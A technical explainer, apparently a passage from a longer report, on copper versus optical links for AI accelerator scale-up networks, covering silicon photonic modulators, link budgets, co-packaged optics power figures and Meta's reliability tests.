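An active electrical cable (AEC) reaches further still because it contains retimers, which read the incoming bits and send out a clean copy, so noise does not build up in the same way. Marvell showed a 7-metre AEC in 2025 and has since announced a 9-metre one that runs at 800 gigabits per second. In *The 400G-Per-Lane Inflection Point*, Astera Labs expects AECs to become the preferred choice for links of up to 7 metres and eventually to work at 400 gigabits per second per lane. Lusted and Nowell, however, describe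 an AEC as comparable to a pluggable optical transceiver. Both need signal-processing chips at each end, so an AEC loses part of copper's advantage in power and cost.

A different network layout could also keep the cables short. Google connects its TPU accelerators in a torus, a grid that wraps around at the edges and links each chip only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that this works well for the ring exchanges of tensor parallelism but can cause congestion in the all-to-all exchanges of expert parallelism. A torus is therefore only a partial substitute for longer links.

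### Where copper runs out

Many of the engineers' forecasts that seem to conflict are about different distances. Broadcom, the switch-chip maker, expects copper to remain the main choice within racks until at least 2028, according to a TrendForce forecast published by I-Connect007. In October 2026, Rakesh Chopra of Cisco said a shift to optics was near because scale-up domains were outgrowing the rack (Anthony, 2026, *AI infrastructure networking moves from copper to optics*). Both could be right. Lusted likewise expects optics to replace copper inside the rack only over time, and shows links between racks as already optical.

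The size of the racks gives a rough idea of copper's limit at 200 gigabits per second. If operators place NVL72-style racks side by side and connect every GPU to every switch, the longest cable across two racks (144 GPUs) has to cover 0.8 metres vertically, 0.6 metres sideways and perhaps 0.3 metres of bends, or 1.7 metres in total. Most passive cables cannot reach that far, but an active one easily can. With four racks (288 GPUs), the longest cable is about 2.9 metres, which is within the reach that Semtech and Alavirad give but beyond the reach that Marvell gives.

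Alavirad's densest layout for 512 GPUs fills twelve racks, four of them for switches. Even with the switches in the middle, some cables would have to run 4.2 metres sideways before going up or down. Only retimed copper could cover that distance, and the operator would need tens of thousands of lanes of it. At 200 gigabits per second, the premise is false for 72 GPUs, doubtful for 144, plausible at around 300 and strong at 500 or more.

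Copper's reach is shorter at 400 gigabits per second. If cable makers meet the 1-metre target, passive copper could still serve a single dense rack, and the premise would hold only for domains that span several racks. If passive cables reach only tens of centimetres, they could not connect even the 72 GPUs of today's rack in its present layout. Kochuparambil and Weaver hope for active cables of 2 to 3 metres, which would be enough for two racks and perhaps four. Alavirad expects the move to 400 gigabits per second to bring optics into the scale-up network.

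## How a silicon photonic link works

An optical link replaces only the middle of an electrical one. Data still leaves the sending chip and enters the receiving chip as voltages on metal, but in between it travels as light through glass fibre. The fibre loses about a third of a decibel per kilometre at the wavelengths these links use, while a copper link may lose 40 decibels between two chips in the same machine. Most of the difficulty is in converting the data to light and back.

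### From one chip to the next

Inside an accelerator, data moves over many slow parallel wires. A serialiser merges the data from these wires into one fast lane. At 200 gigabits per second, each symbol in the lane lasts 9.4 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

The chip's voltages are usually too small to operate the modulator, so the link needs a driver. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put the core voltage of advanced chips at 0.6 to 0.75 volts in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, a review mainly from Hewlett Packard Labs. The two fastest modulators they analyse need swings of 1.6 and 1.8 volts.

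The laser shines continuously. The modulator lets more or less of its light through as the driver's voltage changes, which turns the four voltage levels of PAM4 into four levels of brightness. A waveguide, a strip of silicon surrounded by glass, carries the light to a coupler, which passes it into the fibre. The waveguide is under half a micrometre wide and the light-carrying core of the fibre is nearly twenty times wider, so some light is lost at each coupling. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel each metre of fibre. Signals travel about as fast in a good copper cable, so optics do not shorten this delay.

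At the far end, a germanium photodetector absorbs the light. As *Low Temperature Characteristics of Ge-on-Si Waveguide Photodetectors* explains, each photon with enough energy frees an electron and leaves behind a positively charged hole, and an electric field pulls the two apart. The transimpedance amplifier then converts the resulting current to a voltage.

The receiver then recovers the data. An equaliser reverses some of the distortion the components added, and a clock recovery circuit detects when each symbol begins so that the receiver reads it at the right moment. Error correction repairs the few bits that are still wrong. In fast links, a DSP handles much of this. Finally, a deserialiser spreads the data over parallel wires again.

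### Silicon and the laser

Silicon is transparent to infrared light at 1.3 micrometres, the usual wavelength for short links in data centres. It also bends light much more strongly than glass, so a narrow strip can guide light around tight corners. Chip factories can pattern thousands of such strips on one wafer. *Roadmapping the next generation of silicon photonics* (Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of these factories also offer germanium photodetectors as a standard part. It adds that the number of components on a photonic chip is usually limited by the gaps between them, which must be much wider than the components themselves to keep light and electrical signals from leaking between them.

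Silicon is a very poor material for a laser. An electron emits light when it drops from a higher energy state to a lower one. In silicon, the two states also differ in momentum, and a photon carries almost none, so the electron can emit light only if a crystal vibration makes up the difference at the same moment. *High-power, electrically-driven continuous-wave 1.55-μm Si-based multi-quantum well lasers* gives this need for extra momentum as the reason silicon photonics has long lacked an efficient laser.

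Indium phosphide and the related semiconductors grown on it do not have this mismatch, so they emit light efficiently. They can do the other jobs too. *Scalable Emitter Photonic Integrated Circuits on an Open‐Access Indium Phosphide Foundry* (Gupta, Schoenau and colleagues, 2026) describes chips that combine lasers, modulators and detectors in indium phosphide alone. But according to Shekhar and colleagues, wafers of these materials are at most 150 millimetres across, while silicon photonics uses wafers of 200 or 300 millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has four times the area of a 150-millimetre one and fits the equipment in ordinary chip factories. Silicon photonics therefore uses indium phosphide mainly for the laser.

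Manufacturers can bond the laser material to the silicon chip or put the laser in a separate module. *Volumetric Evanescent Edge Coupling for Fiber-to-Chip Optical I/O* (2026) notes that many designs with optics beside a hot processor use a separate laser, because heat shifts a laser's wavelength. Light from a separate laser must pass through one more coupling to reach the modulator.

### Three kinds of modulator

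Another weakness of silicon affects the modulator. In some crystals, a voltage directly changes how fast light travels through the material, but *Prospects and applications of on-chip lasers* describes this effect in silicon as virtually zero. Engineers instead build an electrical junction into the waveguide. A voltage drains mobile charges from the junction, which slightly changes the silicon's refractive index and therefore the speed of light through it.

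A Mach–Zehnder modulator splits the light between two waveguides, or arms, and then joins them again. Waves that arrive in step add up to full brightness, and waves half a cycle apart cancel. For a phase difference φ between the arms, the fraction of light that comes out is

cos²(φ/2).

A voltage on one arm changes φ, which moves the output between bright and dark. Because the effect in silicon is weak, the arm has to be long. For a common type of junction, Huang and colleagues give the product of voltage and length needed for a half-cycle shift as 1 volt-centimetre. A 2-volt driver would therefore need an arm 5 millimetres long. Designers can use shorter arms if they accept a smaller difference between bright and dark.

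An electro-absorption modulator switches a short piece of material between clearer and more opaque. The material, often a mixture of germanium and silicon, absorbs only photons above a certain energy, and the laser's photons are just below it. An electric field lowers this threshold, so the material absorbs them. *A 100 Gb s−1 quantum-confined Stark effect modulator* (Skandalos, Domínguez Bucio and colleagues, 2025) describes a device only 50 micrometres long that carried 100 gigabits per second. But at best, only 11 per cent of the light got through in the clearer state, and the paper's figures imply that the difference between bright and dark was only about 3.6 per cent of the incoming light.

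A micro-ring modulator is a tiny loop of waveguide beside a straight one. Some of the passing light leaks into the loop. Light of wavelength λ builds up there if it fits around the loop a whole number of times, that is, if

m × λ = n × L,

where m is a whole number, n is the effective refractive index and L is the length of the loop. The light that leaks back out then cancels the light going straight past, and the output goes dark. A voltage changes n and therefore the wavelength at which this resonance occurs. Because the light circulates many times, a ring with a radius of 6 to 12 micrometres can do the work of a much longer arm.

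In practice a ring never switches fully on and off. Huang and colleagues model a 256-gigabit-per-second ring whose resonance is 524 picometres wide (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). The driver's 1.8-volt swing moves the resonance by only 59 picometres. The laser's wavelength is on the slope of the resonance, where this shift changes the output from about 38 to 55 per cent of the light. That difference of 17 percentage points is nearly five times what Skandalos and colleagues obtained from their electro-absorption device.

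Engineers compare the energy use of such parts in picojoules per bit. A link that uses 1 picojoule per bit needs 1 watt to carry 1 terabit per second. A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule.

| Modulator | Size | Switching energy (femtojoules per bit) | Electrical bandwidth | Temperature range without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach–Zehnder | 1 to several millimetres long | About 200, by the calculation below | About 60 GHz or more | More than 50°C |
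| Electro-absorption | About 50 micrometres long | Under 63 | Over 65 GHz; over 110 in one device | More than 50°C |
| Micro-ring | 12 to 24 micrometres across | Under 100 | 45 to 67 GHz; over 110 in one device | Less than 1°C |

A modulator's bandwidth is the highest frequency to which it responds well. All three types can be fast enough for the 53 GHz signal of a 200-gigabit lane. *C2PO* (2025) gives the length of a Mach–Zehnder modulator as several millimetres, and *Celestial AI Photonic Fabric Module* (Winterbottom, 2025) gives it as 1 to 1.2 millimetres. An electrical signal takes a noticeable time to travel that far, so designers run it along the arm beside the light and end the line in a resistor, which draws power constantly. A signal that switches between −1 and +1 volt across a typical 50-ohm resistor uses 20 milliwatts, or 200 femtojoules per bit at 100 gigabits per second.

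The highest bandwidths in the table are from research devices. *imec debuts 110GHz-plus C-band GeSi EA modulator on its 300mm silicon platform* (2025) describes an electro-absorption modulator that carried 400 gigabits per second, but its makers had not yet tested it at data-centre temperatures. *400-Gbps/λ Ultrafast Silicon Microring Modulator for Scalable Optical Compute Interconnects* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ring modulator that reached the same speed using six signal levels.

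The temperature ranges come from Winterbottom, who was chief technology officer of Celestial AI, which Marvell has since bought. Celestial AI had chosen electro-absorption modulators and presented them as "The only solution for Scale-Up Interconnect". The low figure for rings is fair, but a ring can work over a much wider range if a heater corrects the drift.

### Why a ring needs a heater

Silicon's refractive index rises with temperature, so a ring's resonance moves to longer wavelengths as the chip heats up. Huang and colleagues give a typical drift of 80 picometres per degree. The two rings they study most closely have resonances 354 and 524 picometres wide, so a change of 4 to 7 degrees moves the resonance by its full width. Even a change of less than one degree matters, because it moves the resonances as far as the data signal does, which is only 44 and 59 picometres.

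An industry agreement that Huang and colleagues cite requires optical engines with separate lasers to work at case temperatures from 15 to 85°C. Over that range, an uncorrected resonance would drift by 5.6 nanometres, more than ten times its width.

Heat also shifts the wavelength at which electro-absorption modulators work best. In the device of Skandalos and colleagues, this wavelength drifts by about 0.6 nanometres per degree, several times as much as a ring's resonance. The modulators tolerate this better than rings do because they work over a much wider band, about 30 nanometres by Winterbottom's figures, and because changing the steady bias voltage can offset part of the drift.

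A ring's control loop contains a photodetector, which measures the light leaving the ring, and a circuit that adjusts a heater to keep the resonance at the right wavelength. The heater can only lengthen the resonant wavelength, so designers make the ring slightly too small. Its resonance is then at too short a wavelength when the chip is cold, and the heater raises it to the right one.

In Huang and colleagues' example, the ring's cold resonance is about 2.45 nanometres below the laser's wavelength and must move to 0.21 nanometres above it. Warming the package from 25 to 45°C supplies 1.09 nanometres of the shift, the ring's absorption of laser light supplies 0.92, and the steady bias voltage supplies 0.10. The heater must supply the remaining 0.55, which takes 3.4 milliwatts, or 13 femtojoules per bit at 256 gigabits per second. These figures come from a model and exclude the control circuit,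 but they suggest that the heater need not use much power in a fast link.

The ring's temperature is hard to control because the ring absorbs more light, and warms further, as its resonance moves towards the laser's wavelength. With enough light, the same laser and heater settings can leave the ring at either of two stable temperatures, only one of which is useful. For one of their rings, Huang and colleagues calculate that the controller has to raise the heater to 16 milliwatts briefly and then reduce it to 6.9, because switching straight to 6.9 would leave the resonance at the wrong wavelength.

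Manufacturing variation adds to the problem, because a 1-nanometre error in the waveguide's width shifts the resonance by about 1 nanometre. Converge Digest's *NewPhotonics introduces heaterless micro ring modulator* reports the company's claim that it can keep rings stable without heaters. If the method works in volume production, it would remove the main objection to rings, but the evidence so far is a product announcement.

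### The link budget

A link works only if enough light reaches the photodetector. Engineers check this with a link budget, which subtracts every loss from the laser's power. They state losses in decibels so that they can add successive losses instead of multiplying them. A loss of 3 decibels halves the light. They state absolute power in dBm, or decibels relative to 1 milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 milliwatt, +10 dBm is 10 milliwatts and −10 dBm is 0.1 milliwatts.

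The budget below is illustrative. It assumes a separate laser, so the light goes through three couplings: from the laser's fibre into the transmitter chip, from that chip into the link's fibre, and from that fibre into the receiver chip. The table groups the losses by type, not in the order they occur.

| Item | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | | +10 dBm (10 mW) |
| Three couplings at 1.5 dB each | −4.5 dB | +5.5 dBm (3.5 mW) |
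| Modulator | −6 dB | −0.5 dBm (0.89 mW) |
| Waveguides, fibre and connectors | −3 dB | −3.5 dBm (0.45 mW) |
| Least power the receiver needs | | −7 dBm (0.20 mW) |
| Margin | | 3.5 dB |

The margin has to cover ageing, dirt on connectors, temperature changes and variation between parts. If a component loses one more decibel, the margin falls to 2.5 decibels. To restore it, the laser has to supply 12.6 milliwatts of light instead of 10, an increase of 26 per cent. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025) assumes that lasers turn 30 per cent of their electrical power into light. At that efficiency, the extra decibel raises the laser's electrical power from 33 to 42 milliwatts per lane, or from 0.17 to 0.21 picojoules per bit at 200 gigabits per second.

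Coupling losses are especially important because the link has several couplings. The same paper assumes a loss of 3 decibels for each. Three such couplings would weaken the light by 9 decibels instead of 4.5, and it would arrive 1 decibel too weak. The laser would then need 28 milliwatts to restore the original margin.

Huang and colleagues calculate a power budget for lanes at 200 gigabits per second and above. Their laser supplies +11.5 dBm. The light loses 1 decibel entering the chip, 7.7 at the ring, 1.5 in the chip's waveguides, 1 on leaving the chip and 1 in the fibre and connectors. The signal arrives at −0.7 dBm, and the Ethernet standard they use requires −3.2 dBm, which leaves a margin of 2.5 decibels. From the ring onwards, they measure the difference between the brightest and dimmest levels rather than average power. Measured in the same way, the illustrative link would fall 0.3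 decibels short of the standard, so its receiver is more typical of a slower lane.

Slower lanes need less light partly because they can use two levels of brightness instead of four. Four levels are closer together, so the receiver needs 4.8 decibels more light to tell them apart. Winterbottom reported a usable signal at −10.5 dBm on two-level lanes of 56 gigabits per second, less than a fifth of the light that the Ethernet standard requires. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the standard, unlike a laboratory test, has to allow for imperfect parts from many suppliers.

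### Several wavelengths in one fibre

A fibre can carry light of many wavelengths at once without the signals disturbing each other. Wavelength multiplexing uses this to put several lanes in one fibre. At the far end, filters send each wavelength to its own photodetector.

Rings are particularly suitable for this because each one affects only light close to its resonance, so designers can place a row of them along a single waveguide, each tuned to a different wavelength. In the design Hu and colleagues describe for linking two XPUs, another 8 or 16 rings at the receiver separate the wavelengths. A Mach–Zehnder modulator affects all wavelengths alike, so each lane needs its own waveguide, and the transmitter needs an extra component to combine the lanes.

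The number of wavelengths is limited because each ring resonates at a series of wavelengths. All the lanes have to fit in the gap between two neighbouring resonances, or a ring would also modulate another ring's lane. Huang and colleagues calculate that this gap is 11.1 nanometres in the ring for 256 gigabits per second, so eight wavelengths can be about 1.4 nanometres apart, nearly three times the width of each resonance.

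A ring responds quickly only if light leaves it quickly, which broadens its resonance and leaves less room for other wavelengths. The ring with which Hu and colleagues reached 400 gigabits per second has a resonance 0.88 nanometres wide and a gap of 7 nanometres between one resonance and the next. Eight wavelengths spaced evenly across that gap would be 0.88 nanometres apart, so the resonances of their rings would overlap badly. Hu and colleagues tested the device on one wavelength at a time, so the result does not show that eight lanes of 400 gigabits per second could share a fibre.

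Designers can reach the same total data rate by varying the number of wavelengths and the speed of each. Huang and colleagues' comparison includes a transmitter with eight wavelengths at 256 gigabits per second each and another with sixteen at 128. Both carry about 2 terabits per second.

### A few fast lanes or many slow ones

Each GPU in an NVL72 sends 7.2 terabits per second over NVLink. The table shows how many lanes and fibres would carry this in one direction, ignoring the bits added for coding and error correction.

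| Lane speed (gigabits per second) | Wavelengths per fibre | Lanes | Fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 200 | 8 | 36 | 5 |
| 32 | 16 | 225 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 720 | 720 |

Fast lanes need fewer modulators, detectors and fibres, but place much heavier demands on the electronics. Slow lanes save energy mainly in signal processing. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) argued that extra optical channels can be worthwhile because they remove electronic circuits.

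The possible saving is large because the electronics use far more energy than the modulator. For an 8-gigabit-per-second lane, *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms* lists 50 femtojoules per bit for the modulator's driver and 60 for the receiver. A conventional clock recovery circuit uses 1,900. If the transmitter sends its clock as light alongside the data, the receiver can use a simpler circuit, and many slow lanes can share one clock. Slow signals are also less distorted, so they need less equalisation.

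Hu and colleagues ran the same ring modulator with and without a DSP. At 32 gigabits per second it worked without one, using two levels and a swing of 0.43 volts, low enough for a chip to supply without a separate driver. At 400 gigabits per second it needed six levels, a larger voltage and a DSP. At the lower speed the modulator alone used 0.97 femtojoules per bit, but the short electrical connection between the XPU and the optical engine would need up to 1.25 picojoules per bit, over a thousand times as much.

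Winterbottom's measurements better represent a whole link. At 56 gigabits per second per lane, the electronics used 2.4 picojoules per bit and the laser used 0.7, so the electronics took more than three quarters of the energy even at this moderate speed and without a full DSP. Avoiding the DSP also reduces delay, which Huang and colleagues consider essential for scale-up networks.

Slow lanes use more energy per bit to heat their rings, because a ring's heater draws about as much power in a slow lane as in a fast one. A 3.4-milliwatt heater uses 13 femtojoules per bit at 256 gigabits per second but 106 at 32. Each additional lane also needs its own modulator, detector and amplifier, any of which can fail. For the slowest lanes, the tightest limit is fibre. Lee (2026), in *Reconfigurable Free-Space Optical Interconnects*, estimates that lanes below 10 gigabits per second can deliver only 1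 to 5 terabits per second in total before a package runs out of space for fibres. That is too little for a current GPU. Lee proposes replacing the fibres with beams aimed through the air by tiny mirrors. Wavelength multiplexing is a more conventional solution, and using sixteen wavelengths at 32 gigabits per second each keeps the number of fibres manageable.

MicroLED links take the slow approach furthest and use no lasers or silicon modulators. A microLED is a light source a few to tens of micrometres wide, originally developed for displays, that a circuit can switch on and off several billion times per second. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* describes an 800-gigabit-per-second link made of 400 microLEDs, each carrying 2 gigabits per second, in a square less than a millimetre across. A single imaging fibre of the kind used in medical endoscopes carries all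 the channels, because it contains thousands of separate cores. The link reaches up to 50 metres and needs no DSP.

Microsoft estimates that the microLED design could use up to 68 per cent less power than conventional optical cables and fail up to 100 times less often. MicroLEDs tolerate heat better than lasers, and spare channels can take over from broken ones. The estimates don't compare the design with silicon photonics built into a processor's package, which has a shorter electrical path and uses less power than conventional optical cables. The link would need 3,600 channels in each direction to match one GPU's NVLink bandwidth. Microsoft expects to sell the cables by late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*. Marvell is also investing in microLED links.

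## Where the optics sit: pluggable, near-packaged and co-packaged

Fibre easily covers the distances that copper cannot, so the third premise is about power, reliability and cost. All three depend on how far the electrical signal travels between the chip and the optics.

### Four positions

Most optical links use pluggable transceivers, replaceable modules that plug into the front of a switch or server. Arista's chairman, Andy Bechtolsheim, said in late 2025 that they made up 99.9 per cent of all optics shipped, according to Converge Digest's *Arista’s Andy Bechtolsheim*. A standard module contains the optical components, their driver and amplifier, and a digital signal processor (DSP). Linear pluggable optics (LPO) omit the DSP.

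The other two designs move the optical engine, the assembly that converts between electrical signals and light, away from the front of the machine. Near-packaged optics (NPO) place the engine next to the main chip's package, the housing that connects the chip to the circuit board. Co-packaged optics (CPO) place it inside the package. The path lengths in the table come from *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

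| Design | Electrical path from chip to optics | DSP in the optics | Replacing a failed optical engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable transceiver | 15 to 30 cm | Yes | Unplug the module |
| Linear pluggable | 15 to 30 cm | No | Unplug the module |
| Near-packaged | Between the two | No | Remove the engine from its socket |
| Co-packaged | Tens of millimetres | No | Often means replacing the whole package or machine |

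A shorter electrical path saves energy because less of the signal is lost. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives the electrical loss at 200 gigabits per second as up to 22 decibels for a pluggable transceiver and about 4 for co-packaged optics. A 22-decibel loss leaves less than 1 per cent of the signal's power, so the pluggable's DSP has to restore the signal before it reaches the modulator. With co-packaged optics, about 40 per cent is left, and a simple analogue driver can pass the signal on. The main chip can also use weaker transmitters, which take up less of its crowded edge.

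Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP accounts for about half of a transceiver's power. Linear pluggables avoid that power use without moving the optics, but the main chip then has to correct for the whole path. Alavirad expects them to succeed first in network cards, where the path is short and always the same, unlike in a switch, where every port has a different path.

Optica, the optics society, reports Bechtolsheim's figures for modules at 1.6 terabits per second. A module with a DSP uses 25 watts, while linear pluggable and co-packaged optics each use 10 watts. On these figures, nearly all the saving in the optics comes from removing the DSP rather than from moving the optics closer to the main chip. Bechtolsheim's company sells switches that use pluggable modules, and the figures leave out the main chip, which uses more power to drive a linear pluggable.

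### Power for 72 GPUs

Each GPU in an NVL72 sends 7.2 terabits per second over NVLink. Carrying that traffic over pluggable optics would take nine transceivers of 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU, 4.5 at the GPU and 4.5 at the switches. Nvidia puts the power of a pluggable interface at "often 30W", so the optics would need 270 watts per GPU and 19.4 kilowatts for the whole rack.

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, quote Huang's estimate of 20 kilowatts, which is nearly the same. The match is weak confirmation, since Huang may have started from the same 30 watts. Nvidia does not give the speed of its 30-watt interface, but Meta reported about 15 watts for a pluggable module running at 800 gigabits per second, which scales to about 30 watts at 1.6 terabits per second.

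Nvidia's 2025 figure for co-packaged optics is "as low as 9W" for 1.6 terabits per second. This is plausible, because Patel and colleagues estimate 4 to 5 watts per 800 gigabits per second for one of Nvidia's co-packaged switches, including the lasers, or 8 to 10 watts for 1.6 terabits. The table repeats the calculation with each figure.

| Optics | Watts per 1.6 terabits per second, one end | Watts per GPU, both ends | Kilowatts for 72 GPUs |
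|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable with DSP, Nvidia | 30 | 270 | 19.4 |
| Pluggable with DSP, Bechtolsheim | 25 | 225 | 16.2 |
| Co-packaged, Meta's figure for Broadcom's switch | 10.8 | 97 | 7.0 |
| Linear pluggable, Bechtolsheim | 10 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Co-packaged, Nvidia | 9 | 81 | 5.8 |

Passive copper needs almost no power for the same job, and active copper needs about 0.8 kilowatts. Co-packaged optics would therefore increase the power use of a scale-up network that copper can still serve. The increase would be about 5 per cent of the rack's 120-kilowatt power budget with Nvidia's co-packaged figure and 16 per cent with its pluggable one. In a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, a larger domain would have to raise output per GPU by at least those percentages to be worthwhile. A 5 per cent gain should be easy to reach for workloads that benefit from large domains, but 16 per cent would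 be much harder. The optics' power use also grows with bandwidth. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia's next generation to double NVLink to 14.4 terabits per second per GPU, which would require 540 watts per GPU for pluggable optics or 162 watts for co-packaged optics.

### Nvidia's efficiency claims

In 2025 Nvidia said that its co-packaged switches were 3.5 times as power-efficient as earlier designs. The claim compares the power used by an optical port in scale-out switches with pluggable transceivers and in those with co-packaged optics. It excludes the switch chip and the rest of the cluster, and it is not a comparison with copper. The page containing the claim also lists 30 watts for the pluggable design and 9 watts for the co-packaged one, a ratio of 3.3.

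Nvidia now claims a fivefold reduction in power for its Ethernet switches, from 25 watts per port to 5. It again omits the port's speed, and the two numbers are hard to reconcile with other figures at any one speed. At 800 gigabits per second, 5 watts agrees with Patel and colleagues' estimate, but 25 is far above the 15 to 17 watts that they and Meta give for pluggable modules. At 1.6 terabits, 25 watts agrees with Bechtolsheim's figure, but 5 is little more than half of what Nvidia gave in 2025. A threefold reduction, or a saving of about two thirds, has better support. Meta's figures for Broadcom's switch imply a saving of about 65 per cent.

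Even a large power saving per port makes little difference to a whole cluster if it applies only to the scale-out network. Patel and colleagues estimate that networking uses 9 per cent of the power of a large cluster with three layers of switches. Co-packaged switches would cut networking power by 23 per cent, which saves 2 per cent of the cluster's total. Because these switches have many ports, an operator may be able to remove one layer, which would raise the total saving to 4 per cent.

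### Meta's tests of co-packaged switches

Pluggable optics fail much more often than copper cables, which makes reliability as important as power. The best public evidence on co-packaged optics comes from Meta, which tested 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches. Each switch carries 51.2 terabits per second, or 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. Meta counted its results in port-hours, so one switch running for one hour adds 128 port-hours.

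Meta's 2025 paper covered 1.05 million port-hours, or about 23 days if all 15 switches ran throughout. No link failed, and error correction could repair every block of data that arrived with errors. Broadcom (2025) announced the result as one million port-hours without a link flap, a brief loss of connection that can interrupt a training job.

The first result, a million hours without a failure, could not show that co-packaged optics were more reliable than pluggable modules. If failures are random, a true rate of one per 350,000 hours would still produce no failures in about 5 per cent of such tests. Meta later reported a mean time between failures of about 550,000 hours for comparable pluggable modules across its operations.

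Meta then extended the test to 15 million port-hours, or about 11 months. Patel and colleagues report a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours for the co-packaged ports and 0.5 to 1 million for the pluggable modules. If Meta used all 15 million hours to calculate the co-packaged figure, it saw about six failures. With so few, the true mean could plausibly be from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. Even 1.1 million is twice the 550,000 hours of the pluggables, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

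Drew Alduino, who directs optical infrastructure at Meta, described the result as a fivefold improvement, according to Converge Digest. Alduino also warned that "what really matters is whether the link stays up", because firmware faults and brief resets can disrupt training even when no component has failed.

Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Meta had collected more than 50 million device-hours on a second phase of co-packaged systems. Early results again favoured co-packaging, but Alduino said that Meta needed longer-term data to settle on a mean time between failures. He no longer doubted that the industry could build such systems, but Meta still had to decide whether to deploy them, given the possible costs in repair and spare capacity.

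Nvidia claims higher figures, with ten times the resilience of pluggable networks in 2025 and 15 times now. It attributes the gain partly to fewer components in the network, so the figures may measure something broader than the failure rate of a port. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged switches, which should yield large-scale field data. Lambda and Nvidia announced the deployment only in November 2026, so it offers little evidence yet of how the optics age.

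A scale-up network would need far more reliable links than a scale-out network with the same number of GPUs, because it carries much more data. At 7.2 terabits per second, each GPU needs the equivalent of 36 400-gigabit ports, counting both ends. The table applies Meta's two figures to such a network, assuming both refer to 400-gigabit ports.

| Domain | Ports | Average time between failures, pluggable | Average time between failures, co-packaged |
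|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 2,592 | 9 days | 42 days |
| 512 GPUs | 18,432 | 30 hours | 6 days |

Pluggable optics would be very hard to use in a 512-GPU domain that has to work almost as one machine if a failure occurred every 30 hours. A failure every six days is manageable only if the domain can keep running without the failed link.

### Optics beside an accelerator

All of these tests and deployments involve switches in scale-out networks. They are good evidence that modulators, detectors and fibre connections can survive for months next to a large, hot chip. They also apply to half of an optical scale-up network, the switches, which could use similar optical engines.

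The other half would be beside the accelerators, where conditions are harder. A GPU's heat output rises and falls as it alternates between computing and waiting for data. A micro-ring modulator would have to stay within a fraction of a degree of its target temperature through these changes, which a test in a switch with steadier traffic does not reproduce. Patel and colleagues point out that Meta's test was also in a laboratory, with less dust and probably steadier temperatures than a working data centre. They add that the tested switches used a different optical format from the next generation of products.

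A failure also has different consequences. In a scale-out network, traffic can usually take another route. If a 1.6-terabit-per-second optical engine failed in a rack laid out like the NVL72, the GPU it served would lose its connections to four of the 18 switch chips, and with them 22 per cent of its bandwidth. The other GPUs would have to wait for that GPU in every exchange of data unless the operator took it out of service.

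Direct evidence will take time, because Nvidia's designs for bringing optical engines closer to its computing chips were still prototypes in October 2026, according to Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*. Nvidia's Gilad Shainer expects co-packaged optics to enter scale-up networks with Feynman, the GPU generation after the current Vera Rubin, according to Kim's *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*. TrendForce thinks Marvell matters to Nvidia because it can extend co-packaging beyond switches to custom accelerators, though there is the least evidence for that use.

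### Repairs and replaceable lasers

A technician can replace a pluggable transceiver in moments without opening the machine. If a co-packaged engine fails, the operator may have to remove the whole switch. For the switches Meta tested, that means losing 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second at once. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06 per cent for failures that cannot be repaired in the field. Alduino said Meta had seen no such failures after 15 million device-hours, so the rate may be a projection.

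Manufacturers mainly address this by keeping the laser, often the first part to fail, outside the package. Lambda lists 18 removable laser modules on Nvidia's first co-packaged switch, one for every eight ports. Nvidia also uses one laser for every four lanes instead of one per lane, so fewer can fail, but each failure affects more of the network. A module that serves eight 800-gigabit ports carries 6.4 terabits per second, nearly as much as a current GPU's full NVLink bandwidth. An accelerator with such optics would need to divide its lasers among several modules or have spares that could take over.

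External lasers don't help when a modulator or detector fails. Meta is looking at designs that technicians can service in the field, and an operator can also install spare links. Spare links add expense, draw power, and take up some of the space at the chip's edge that co-packaging was supposed to save.

### Attaching fibres and finding faulty parts

Each fibre has to line up precisely with a waveguide on the photonic chip. Manufacturers fix a row of fibres in a holder called a fibre array unit, then align the whole row. Roger Liang, chairman of the cable and connector maker BizLink, told Digitimes that this assembly step, along with heat and system reliability, was holding back mass deployment more than production capacity was (Tu, 2026, *BizLink's CPO breakthrough hits the hard part*). BizLink was already shipping small volumes, so the problem is scale. Wavelength multiplexing would reduce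 the number of fibres, and connectors at the front of the machine let technicians clean or replace the outer cables. Dust remains a concern, and proving the connector's durability is a large part of Broadcom's work, according to ServeTheHome.

Yield, the share of manufactured parts that work, is a bigger problem for accelerators than for switches. A GPU with 7.2 terabits per second of optics would need five engines of 1.6 terabits per second. If 99 per cent of engines work and a bad one cannot be replaced after assembly, about 5 per cent of finished packages will be faulty, each containing an expensive GPU and its memory. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia's first co-packaged switch has 72 such engines. If 99 per cent of those engines work, only 48 per cent of the switches would be fully working. If 99.9 per cent work, 93 per cent of the switches would be.

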